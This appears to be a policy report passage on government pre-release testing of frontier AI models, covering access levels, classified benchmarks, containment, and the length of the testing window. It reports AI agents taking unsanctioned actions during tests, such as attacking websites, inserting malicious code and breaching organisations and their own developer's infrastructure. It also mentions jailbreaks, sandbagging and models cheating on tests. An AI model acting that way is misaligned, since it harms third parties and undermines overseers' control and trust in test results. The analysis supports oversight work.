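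Some of these models might not have passed the NSA's threshold. Politico reported, according to Semafor, that the vetting would cover only the top American products and exempt cheaper ones. But the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Ruling out even moderately weak safeguards takes about 18 full-time testers for a month. Testing three models at once would take 54 testers, more than CAISI could employ with its entire budget.

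Computing power is a smaller problem for tests that run on the developer's servers. The Institute for Progress budgets computing at 8 percent of CAISI's staff and overhead costs, or about $1 million a year on a $15 million budget. A series of 299 attacks on UK AISI's Zero Energy network costs roughly $50,000 to $130,000, so $1 million would pay for between 8 and 20 of them. An agency running a frontier model itself needs far more computing power. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

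### What each level of access allows

All five major American developers give CAISI early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The kind of access testers get affects what they can conclude.

| Access | What testers can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | What a customer can get the model to do, and how hard its safeguards are to bypass | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
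| Reduced-safeguard version | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | How well the safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model appears to have cheated or noticed the test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities or removes refusals | What the model learned from, and how |
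| Training records | Whether the model had already seen the test questions, and what changed between checkpoints | What the model does in new situations |

Even the ordinary interface can be too slow. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Some now get only days with a model before release, down from weeks. Testers would need about 30 million tokens an hour to fit 299 Zero Energy runs into 30 days at GPT-6.2 Astra's typical usage. With a limit of 10 million tokens an hour, they could do only about 100 runs. If the model failed all of them, testers could rule out a success rate above 3 percent, but not one of 1 or 2 percent.

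The evaluators Axios interviewed were private, and governments may get better terms, but CAISI and UK AISI also rely on voluntary agreements. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said evaluators have to maintain good relationships with the companies, which he thinks leads to short testing windows and limited access.

Reading reasoning traces takes a lot of staff time. The Institute for Progress says evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of them to learn whether a model solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. An agency with six testers might reasonably choose to run fewer tests and read the traces properly.

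If officials had a model's weights, they could retrain it to look for deliberate underperformance without asking the developer to do it, and they could run it on a machine with no outside connection. But the weights are also the most attractive target for a thief, so a developer has good reason not to give them to an agency that can't protect them.

Training records help officials interpret very high scores because they would show whether a company trained its model on the benchmark. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four private assessors checkpoints, source code, training data and access to its monitoring systems where their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Executive Order 14409 doesn't specifically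 ask developers to give officials any of these.

### Whether the benchmark should be secret

Classifying the benchmark makes it harder for developers to train for the test and for attackers to learn from it. It also lets the benchmark include material that would be unsafe to publish. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost 10 to 20 percent of CAISI's annual appropriation. The NSA could use flaws it already knows about, but every flaw it kept for testing would stay unrepaired.

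A developer could record even classified test questions if officials send them to a model on its servers. To keep the questions secret from the developer, officials would need either a binding agreement that it won't record them or a copy of the model on a government machine.

The main argument against keeping the benchmark secret is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. UK AISI disclosed both the router error in its Zero Energy network and the computers' lack of the latest security updates, as Help Net Security reports, so readers can take them into account. If the NSA's benchmark contained a similar error, a developer might have to delay a harmless model, or a dangerous one might fall below the threshold, and outsiders wouldn't know why.

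Semafor's columnist compares the secret framework unfavourably with drug approval and car safety testing, which are public. But he thinks its real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which officials would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair defence of the secrecy if the government uses the results only to prepare its own systems, but a weaker one if officials also use them to delay a company's product.

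Under export controls, the government has for decades published the technical limits above which a product needs review, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes the same compromise for AI. Officials would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, none of which would help a developer train for the test.

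Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research where possible while the NSA did classified work. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and cited CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the Associated Press, CAISI still wasn't publishing its research in November.

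### The NSA's two roles

Under the executive order, the NSA director helps design the benchmark and then decides which models pass its threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch errors. The NSA may also want to spy using the flaws a model finds, which gives it another reason to examine the most capable models first.

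The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This resembles FedRAMP, a programme in which independent assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

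They depend on the Defense Department, which sponsors them and also contains the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting pressure from the department.

The federation concedes that another assessor would take more time and resources, but considers this manageable. It doesn't say how many days this would add. A week with each model, for example, would take almost a quarter of a 30-day window. Checking the benchmark itself before any model arrived would find many of the same errors without using any of the 30 days.

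### When a test causes the harm

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so delaying a launch would not have prevented it. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during cyber evaluations.

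Government tests carry the same risk. UK AISI reported in August that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* says the unapproved actions the institute described that month included attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code. The incident rate was about 8 percent of runs, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 percent. At that rate, a team that did a dozen similar runs would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one incident.

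A government tester needs working containment before the 30 days begin. The simulated network should have no route to the public internet and contain no real passwords. Any websites or software downloads that a task requires should be local copies. The testers need a record of the model's actions that the model can't alter, and a way to stop a run at once. Since a Zero Energy run can last more than 40 hours, someone has to be on duty overnight. The testers should try the whole arrangement on an older model first.

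Testers usually access a model on the developer's servers, so they can't fully isolate the test network. It needs at least one connection to those servers, and testers have to make sure that nothing else can pass through it. If the weights were on a government machine, testers could cut that connection too, but they would need a secure building with enough computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for such facilities at an enlarged CAISI, and the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for them for sensitive government work in general.

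Preparation can take much longer than the tests. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, including the time needed to secure it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If the testing window opens when a developer sends the model, an agency that only then starts building a safe place to test it could lose the entire window. The agency would also be tempted to begin testing before the containment was ready. Chan warns that even careful containment may fail against a model much smarter than the people who built it.

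### Whether Americans test first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model," according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

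Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, although American officials may have seen the model earlier. UK AISI didn't get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out three weeks before the report. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to that model.

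*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Google released Argon more widely the next day.

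The US government can reasonably want to repair its own systems first, and each additional testing site is another place a model could leak from. But if American agencies use all 30 days and the developer launches immediately afterwards, British testers get no time before release. A second window would give them time but delay the release further.

If the US and UK tested at the same time, they could divide the work or check each other's results. Transformer reports that they already have an agreement to share research and model testing. It also found that developers' published safety reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Some of CAISI's findings may be secret, but developers would still lose useful warnings before launch if UK AISI had to wait.

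Britain can't insist on access. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

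## Whether thirty days is the right length

The right length for a testing window depends on what officials want to finish before it closes, and people who disagree about the number of days often have different tasks in mind. Prepared testers may learn within two weeks that a model is dangerous. If the developer then has to fix its safeguards and the testers want to check the fix, they need about a month. Repairing government systems can take 90 days or more.

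### The case for each number

ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* cites a CNN report that some of the AI companies that discussed the executive order with the White House wanted 14 days. They had an obvious interest in a shorter wait, since they can't sell a model until it ends. But Ball and Frazier had already suggested two or three weeks for a different reason. They wanted CAISI to warn CISA in time to help defenders prepare, so the developer wouldn't have to repair anything first. They thought companies might agree to a short, fixed period because the alternatives were a compulsory review or the blame for attacks that a test could have predicted.

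Klaas Meinke, head of AI at the security company Hadrian, told SC Media that 30 days is enough because officials are looking for "known categories" of risk, such as bioweapons and hacking. He said the tests are fairly straightforward once a framework exists. He is probably right about attacks that testers have seen before and prepared for, but his argument doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought to test for. John Watters of iCOUNTER called 30 days a reasonable starting point, but thought that what officials were trying to learn mattered more.

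Amy Robertson, chief engineer for cyber intelligence at the defence contractor MITRE, said on a panel the day after Trump signed the order that thirty days "may be enough to identify some of the worst problems", but not to get defenders ready for them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), she and other panellists said that defenders need confirmed findings, a list of what to fix first, and time to coordinate patches between suppliers. They didn't think a month was long enough for any of this.

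The 45-day figure comes from the AI Safety Board bill that opponents blocked in the Senate in September. A 45-day window would give testers 15 more days than the executive order does, about long enough for a second round of fixes.

Under the 90-day draft of the order, the Pentagon would have used the time to examine models with security uses, secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws, according to an Axios report cited by ITPro. Ninety days suits that larger job much better than 30. In the hypothetical repair example, the agency fixed its last flaw on day 79.

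Zvi Mowshowitz objects that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle, and release dates from 2026 support him. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. With a 90-day review, it would have had to hand the model over by 3 June, six days before it launched Mythos 5. Reviews can overlap, so a long window wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of models a company releases, but the public would be using models that were at least three months old. Developers would also be tempted to keep improving a model during its review, which would make the officials' results out of date.

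Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SC Media that a 90-day review could be useful as one checkpoint, but she warned that risks keep changing after release. She wants reviewers to consider what data and systems a model can reach, how much it can do on its own, and which protections are working in everyday use. Customers determine many of these things after they buy access, so a longer window would do little to address her concern.

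### A 30-day calendar

The calendar below is hypothetical. It assumes that the agency has one team to test capabilities and another to test safeguards, and that the developer plans to launch on day 31.

| Days | Step | Work on the new model | What could be ready before day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Set-up | Connect to the model, check usage limits, run a few familiar tasks | Secure test networks, signed access terms, cleared staff, a rehearsal on an older model |
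| 4–12 | Capability runs | Puzzles, searches for real flaws, attacks on ranges | Token budgets, and a decision on which results would be alarming |
| 4–15 | Safeguard tests | Search for jailbreaks and report each one at once | A collection of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models |
| 8–21 | Fixes | The developer repairs its safeguards while the capability team reads transcripts | A named engineer to receive reports |
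| 22–26 | Retest | Attack the final configuration, repeat a sample of capability runs | Automated versions of the repeat tests |
| 27–30 | Report | Brief the developer and the agencies that may have to act | Agreement on who receives the report and who decides |

Suppose the developer provides access a week late but keeps its launch date. If every step takes as long as planned, the developer finishes its fixes on day 28, leaving two days for a retest and a report that together should take nine. The testers have to report something, so they cut the retest first, and the developer launches with fixes that nobody outside the company has checked. If access comes two weeks late, the safeguard tests last until day 29, and the developer gets a list of problems with almost no time to fix them.

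A new checkpoint on day 20 causes a similar problem. Repeating all the capability runs would take until day 28, so the testers would probably repeat only a sample. Fixes to separate filters may still work with the new checkpoint, but the developer has to repeat any safety training it gave the old one. If that takes until day 25, the testers have one day for the retest instead of five.

The access agreement could protect the retest by delaying the launch one day for each day of late access, and by giving testers five days with the developer's final version. The executive order provides for neither, but a developer could accept both voluntarily.

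Much of the work in the last column can take longer than the review. For example, UK AISI spent five months on its hardest range. An agency that has already done this work might finish its set-up in one day and add the two days it saves to the retest. Without that work, even 90 days might not be enough. Meinke's claim that 30 days is enough therefore depends heavily on his condition that a framework already exists.

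If set-up and reporting took the same time, a 14-day window would leave seven days for tests and none for fixes. That could still suit Ball and Frazier, who mainly want a warning that CISA can use. A 45-day window would allow a second round, with ten days of fixes and another five-day retest.

### What extra days buy

In a hypothetical example, officials review 1,000 models, 200 of which would do serious harm if released unchanged. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models, or 160, and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 800, or 80. Officials therefore flag 240 models, of which 67 percent are dangerous. They clear the other 760, including the 40 dangerous models that the test missed, so a cleared model has about a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 20 percent before the test.

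Nobody knows how much the catch rate improves with time. The next table assumes that 30 days of testing catches 80 percent, that testers find dangers at random and at a steady rate, and that false alarms stay at 10 percent.

| Length of testing | Dangerous models caught | Missed | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 106 | 94 | 57% | 12% |
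| 30 days | 160 | 40 | 67% | 5% |
| 45 days | 182 | 18 | 69% | 2% |
| 90 days | 198 | 2 | 71% | 0.2% |

Extending the testing window from 14 days to 30 catches 54 more dangerous models, and extending it from 30 to 90 catches another 38. The second extension delays all 1,000 models by 60 days each, a total of 60,000 days, or about 1,600 days for each additional dangerous model caught.

Assuming a steady rate also overstates the benefit of a longer window. Suppose 30 of the 200 dangerous models have a flaw of a kind that no tester thinks to look for. The test can catch at most 170, however long it runs. If it has caught 160 by day 30, testing for another 60 days can catch only ten more, with 6,000 days of delay for each.

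Extra days hardly change the chance that a flagged model is dangerous. About three warnings in ten are still wrong after 90 days, because searching longer doesn't remove false alarms. To remove them, testers have to check their own findings, for instance by reading transcripts to see whether a model cheated. If officials spent another 30 days on only the 240 flagged models and halved the false alarms, 80 percent of the remaining warnings would be correct. This would add 7,200 days of delay in total, far less than extending the review for every model. That is a good argument for a 30-day review with an extension, as in Gottheimer's bill, provided officials use the extension only when they have found something. The extension would not catch the 40 dangerous models they had already cleared.

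How often a flag is correct also depends on the share of models that are dangerous. If only 20 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same 30-day test would flag 114 models, of which 16, or 14 percent, would be dangerous. Officials would spend most of their time on false alarms. The executive order's threshold reduces this problem by keeping ordinary models out of the review, if the NSA has set it well.

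If developers release every flagged model unchanged and nobody warns the people at risk, none of these reviews prevents any harm, and all 200 dangerous models reach the public. A 14-day test would stop 106 dangerous releases if every correct warning led to a fix, while a 90-day test would stop only about 50 if developers acted on a quarter of its warnings. In this example, a government would gain more from making sure that someone responds to the warnings than from extending the test to three months.

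An agency that can't block a launch could still respond. CISA, for example, could warn hospitals and help them watch for attacks, as Ball and Frazier propose, but it would need the staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that expanding AI reviews while cutting CISA could produce a framework that is "ambitious on paper but thin operationally".

### What delay costs

Developers keep training other models while one is under review. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of the best models in cybersecurity grows by about 16 percent in 30 days (2^(30/143) ≈ 1.16) and about 55 percent in 90. Later models exceeded that trend, so growth may be faster. These figures describe the best models across the industry, and the model under review doesn't necessarily improve during that time.

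The table compares that growth with UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months.

| Window | Who proposed it | Growth in the best models' time horizon | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Some AI companies | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| 30 days | The executive order; Gottheimer's bill | 16% | 25% | 14% |
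| 45 days | The AI Safety Board bill | 24% | 37% | 21% |
| 90 days | The draft order | 55% | 74% | 42% |

If every American developer waits equally long, none loses ground to another, but all of them could lose ground to foreign competitors. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that China was three to six months behind. On his lower estimate, a 90-day window would use up the entire American lead. In June, Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said China was "months, if not now weeks" from comparable models, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The weaker cyber results of China's Kimi K3 in July suggest that "weeks" was too pessimistic, at least for the summer.

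A Chinese company has little reason to volunteer for an American review. It can release an open-weight model at any time, and officials can then test it only after attackers have it. On 22 June, the intelligence partners known as the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that models capable of serious cyber exploitation would be widely available within months. The Cipher Brief notes that outside experts didn't consider the threat wholly new, and that the agencies mostly recommended familiar remedies such as faster patching.

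Delaying a release keeps a new model from both attackers and defenders. Jaya Baloo, a senior executive at the security company Aisle, gives both sides of the argument in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026). She says the best case for restricting access is that a capable model lets far more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Restrictions won't stop the most determined attackers, but they can raise attackers' costs, slow the spread and gain time.

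Baloo still thinks such restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Security teams are short of time, people and tools, while attackers are rarely bound by procurement rules. She compares the policy to the 1990s export controls on cryptography, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. The comparison is imperfect because those controls lasted years, while a testing window lasts weeks.

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) adds that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the developer's staff can monitor and block them. They can instead take an open-weight model that is a few months older, remove its safety training and train it further for hacking. If Saxe is right, holding back a closed model for a month hinders defenders much more than attackers. But monitoring can fail, and UK AISI needed only six hours to jailbreak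 GPT-5.5. The newest closed models also have some capabilities that open-weight models still lack, so a month's delay keeps those capabilities from attackers for longer.

How much defenders lose depends on whether they could have used the month. Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, told the same panel as Castro that many organisations lack the means to check a model's findings and patch at scale. A large software company could repair a lot of code in 30 days, but a rural telephone company might repair none itself and depend on its suppliers.

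Keeping flaws secret for a long time also protects less than it used to, since several people often find the same flaw. The Hacker News quotes Himanshu Anand as saying "the 90 day disclosure policy is dead", and his reasoning also applies to a testing window. Officials who spend 90 days repairing systems in secret benefit only if nobody else uses another model to find the same flaws.

On balance, 30 days is easier to justify than 90. The longer window would mainly allow more time for repairs. A dangerous model has to be kept from the public while repairs are made, but other defenders can have access to it during that time.

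### Alternatives to a fixed window

Developers could give officials access throughout training, not just before launch. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework would do part of this, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend changes, but it couldn't approve or block a release. The blueprint also calls for keeping policymakers informed about how far AI is speeding up its own development.

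With access to earlier checkpoints, testers could set up their tools and learn how a model behaves months before launch. A new version on day 20 would then surprise them less. But test results from an early checkpoint are weak evidence about the finished model, so officials would still need time with the version the developer plans to release. They would also need enough staff to follow several companies all year.

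Evaluators who work inside a company could learn even more. Lau and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory third-party testing in his response to the executive order in June. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for a law, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could hear about a late change on the day engineers made it and watch for problems in daily work that a formal test would miss.

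The main weakness of such a scheme is that its evaluators may not be independent. An evaluator who spends a year in a company's office may start to see its problems the way the staff do. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary scheme when it has the most to hide. Government employees with a legal right to be on site, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be harder to remove.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would require regular outside reviews that don't depend on a launch date. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review large developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent serious risk. But the government could halt a model only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it would have to persuade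 a federal judge. The bill would therefore solve the problem of short access, but it wouldn't make it much easier for the government to act on an ordinary finding.

Releasing a model in stages helps defenders who would otherwise have to wait. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes a larger programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which expanded in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software.

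The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, also likes the idea of stages. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes the alliance's head, Victoria Espinel, praising the executive order's "voluntary and phased approach". Its members are likely to be among the first to get access, so they have more reason to support this approach than the small firms that have to wait.

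Staged release requires deciding who gets access first. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a maker of widely used software could then see whether it qualified, and favouritism would be easier to spot. Partners would still have to wait for the government's 30 days to end, but officials could shorten that wait by letting a few partners start while the government finishes its own tests.

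Testing before a company uses a model internally would cover a period that the current window misses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, backs government evaluations "pre-deployment", a term that can exclude internal use. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, and OpenAI says in the blueprint that its models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

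That breach happened during a test, so testing earlier wouldn't necessarily have prevented it, and any testing before internal use needs strong containment from the first run. A full 30-day review of every new checkpoint would be impractical, since engineers may try several in a week. A short check before a model gets wide access to the company's systems would be more realistic, but it could miss a dangerous ability.

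Retesting after release comes closest to answering Kelley's objection. Officials can examine the model people are using, along with new safeguards and tools, and jailbreaks that appeared after launch. It can also be cheap. A dozen runs on UK AISI's Zero Energy range would cost about $2,000 in computing at the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, although people would still have to read the transcripts. Kelley also recommends reviews after major incidents, citing the US Cyber Safety Review Board as an example. Such boards don't regulate anyone, but they can publish lessons and put pressure on companies.

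Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares frontier AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of new rules and better technology to become safe. Much of that progress came from learning from crashes. Learning from failures is harder to accept with a model that could attack many hospitals at once, so retesting after release can't replace a review before launch.

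Officials also need a way to act on what they find later. Lau and colleagues note that when the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate", so it may be willing to intervene again after a release. Intervening then would be too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.
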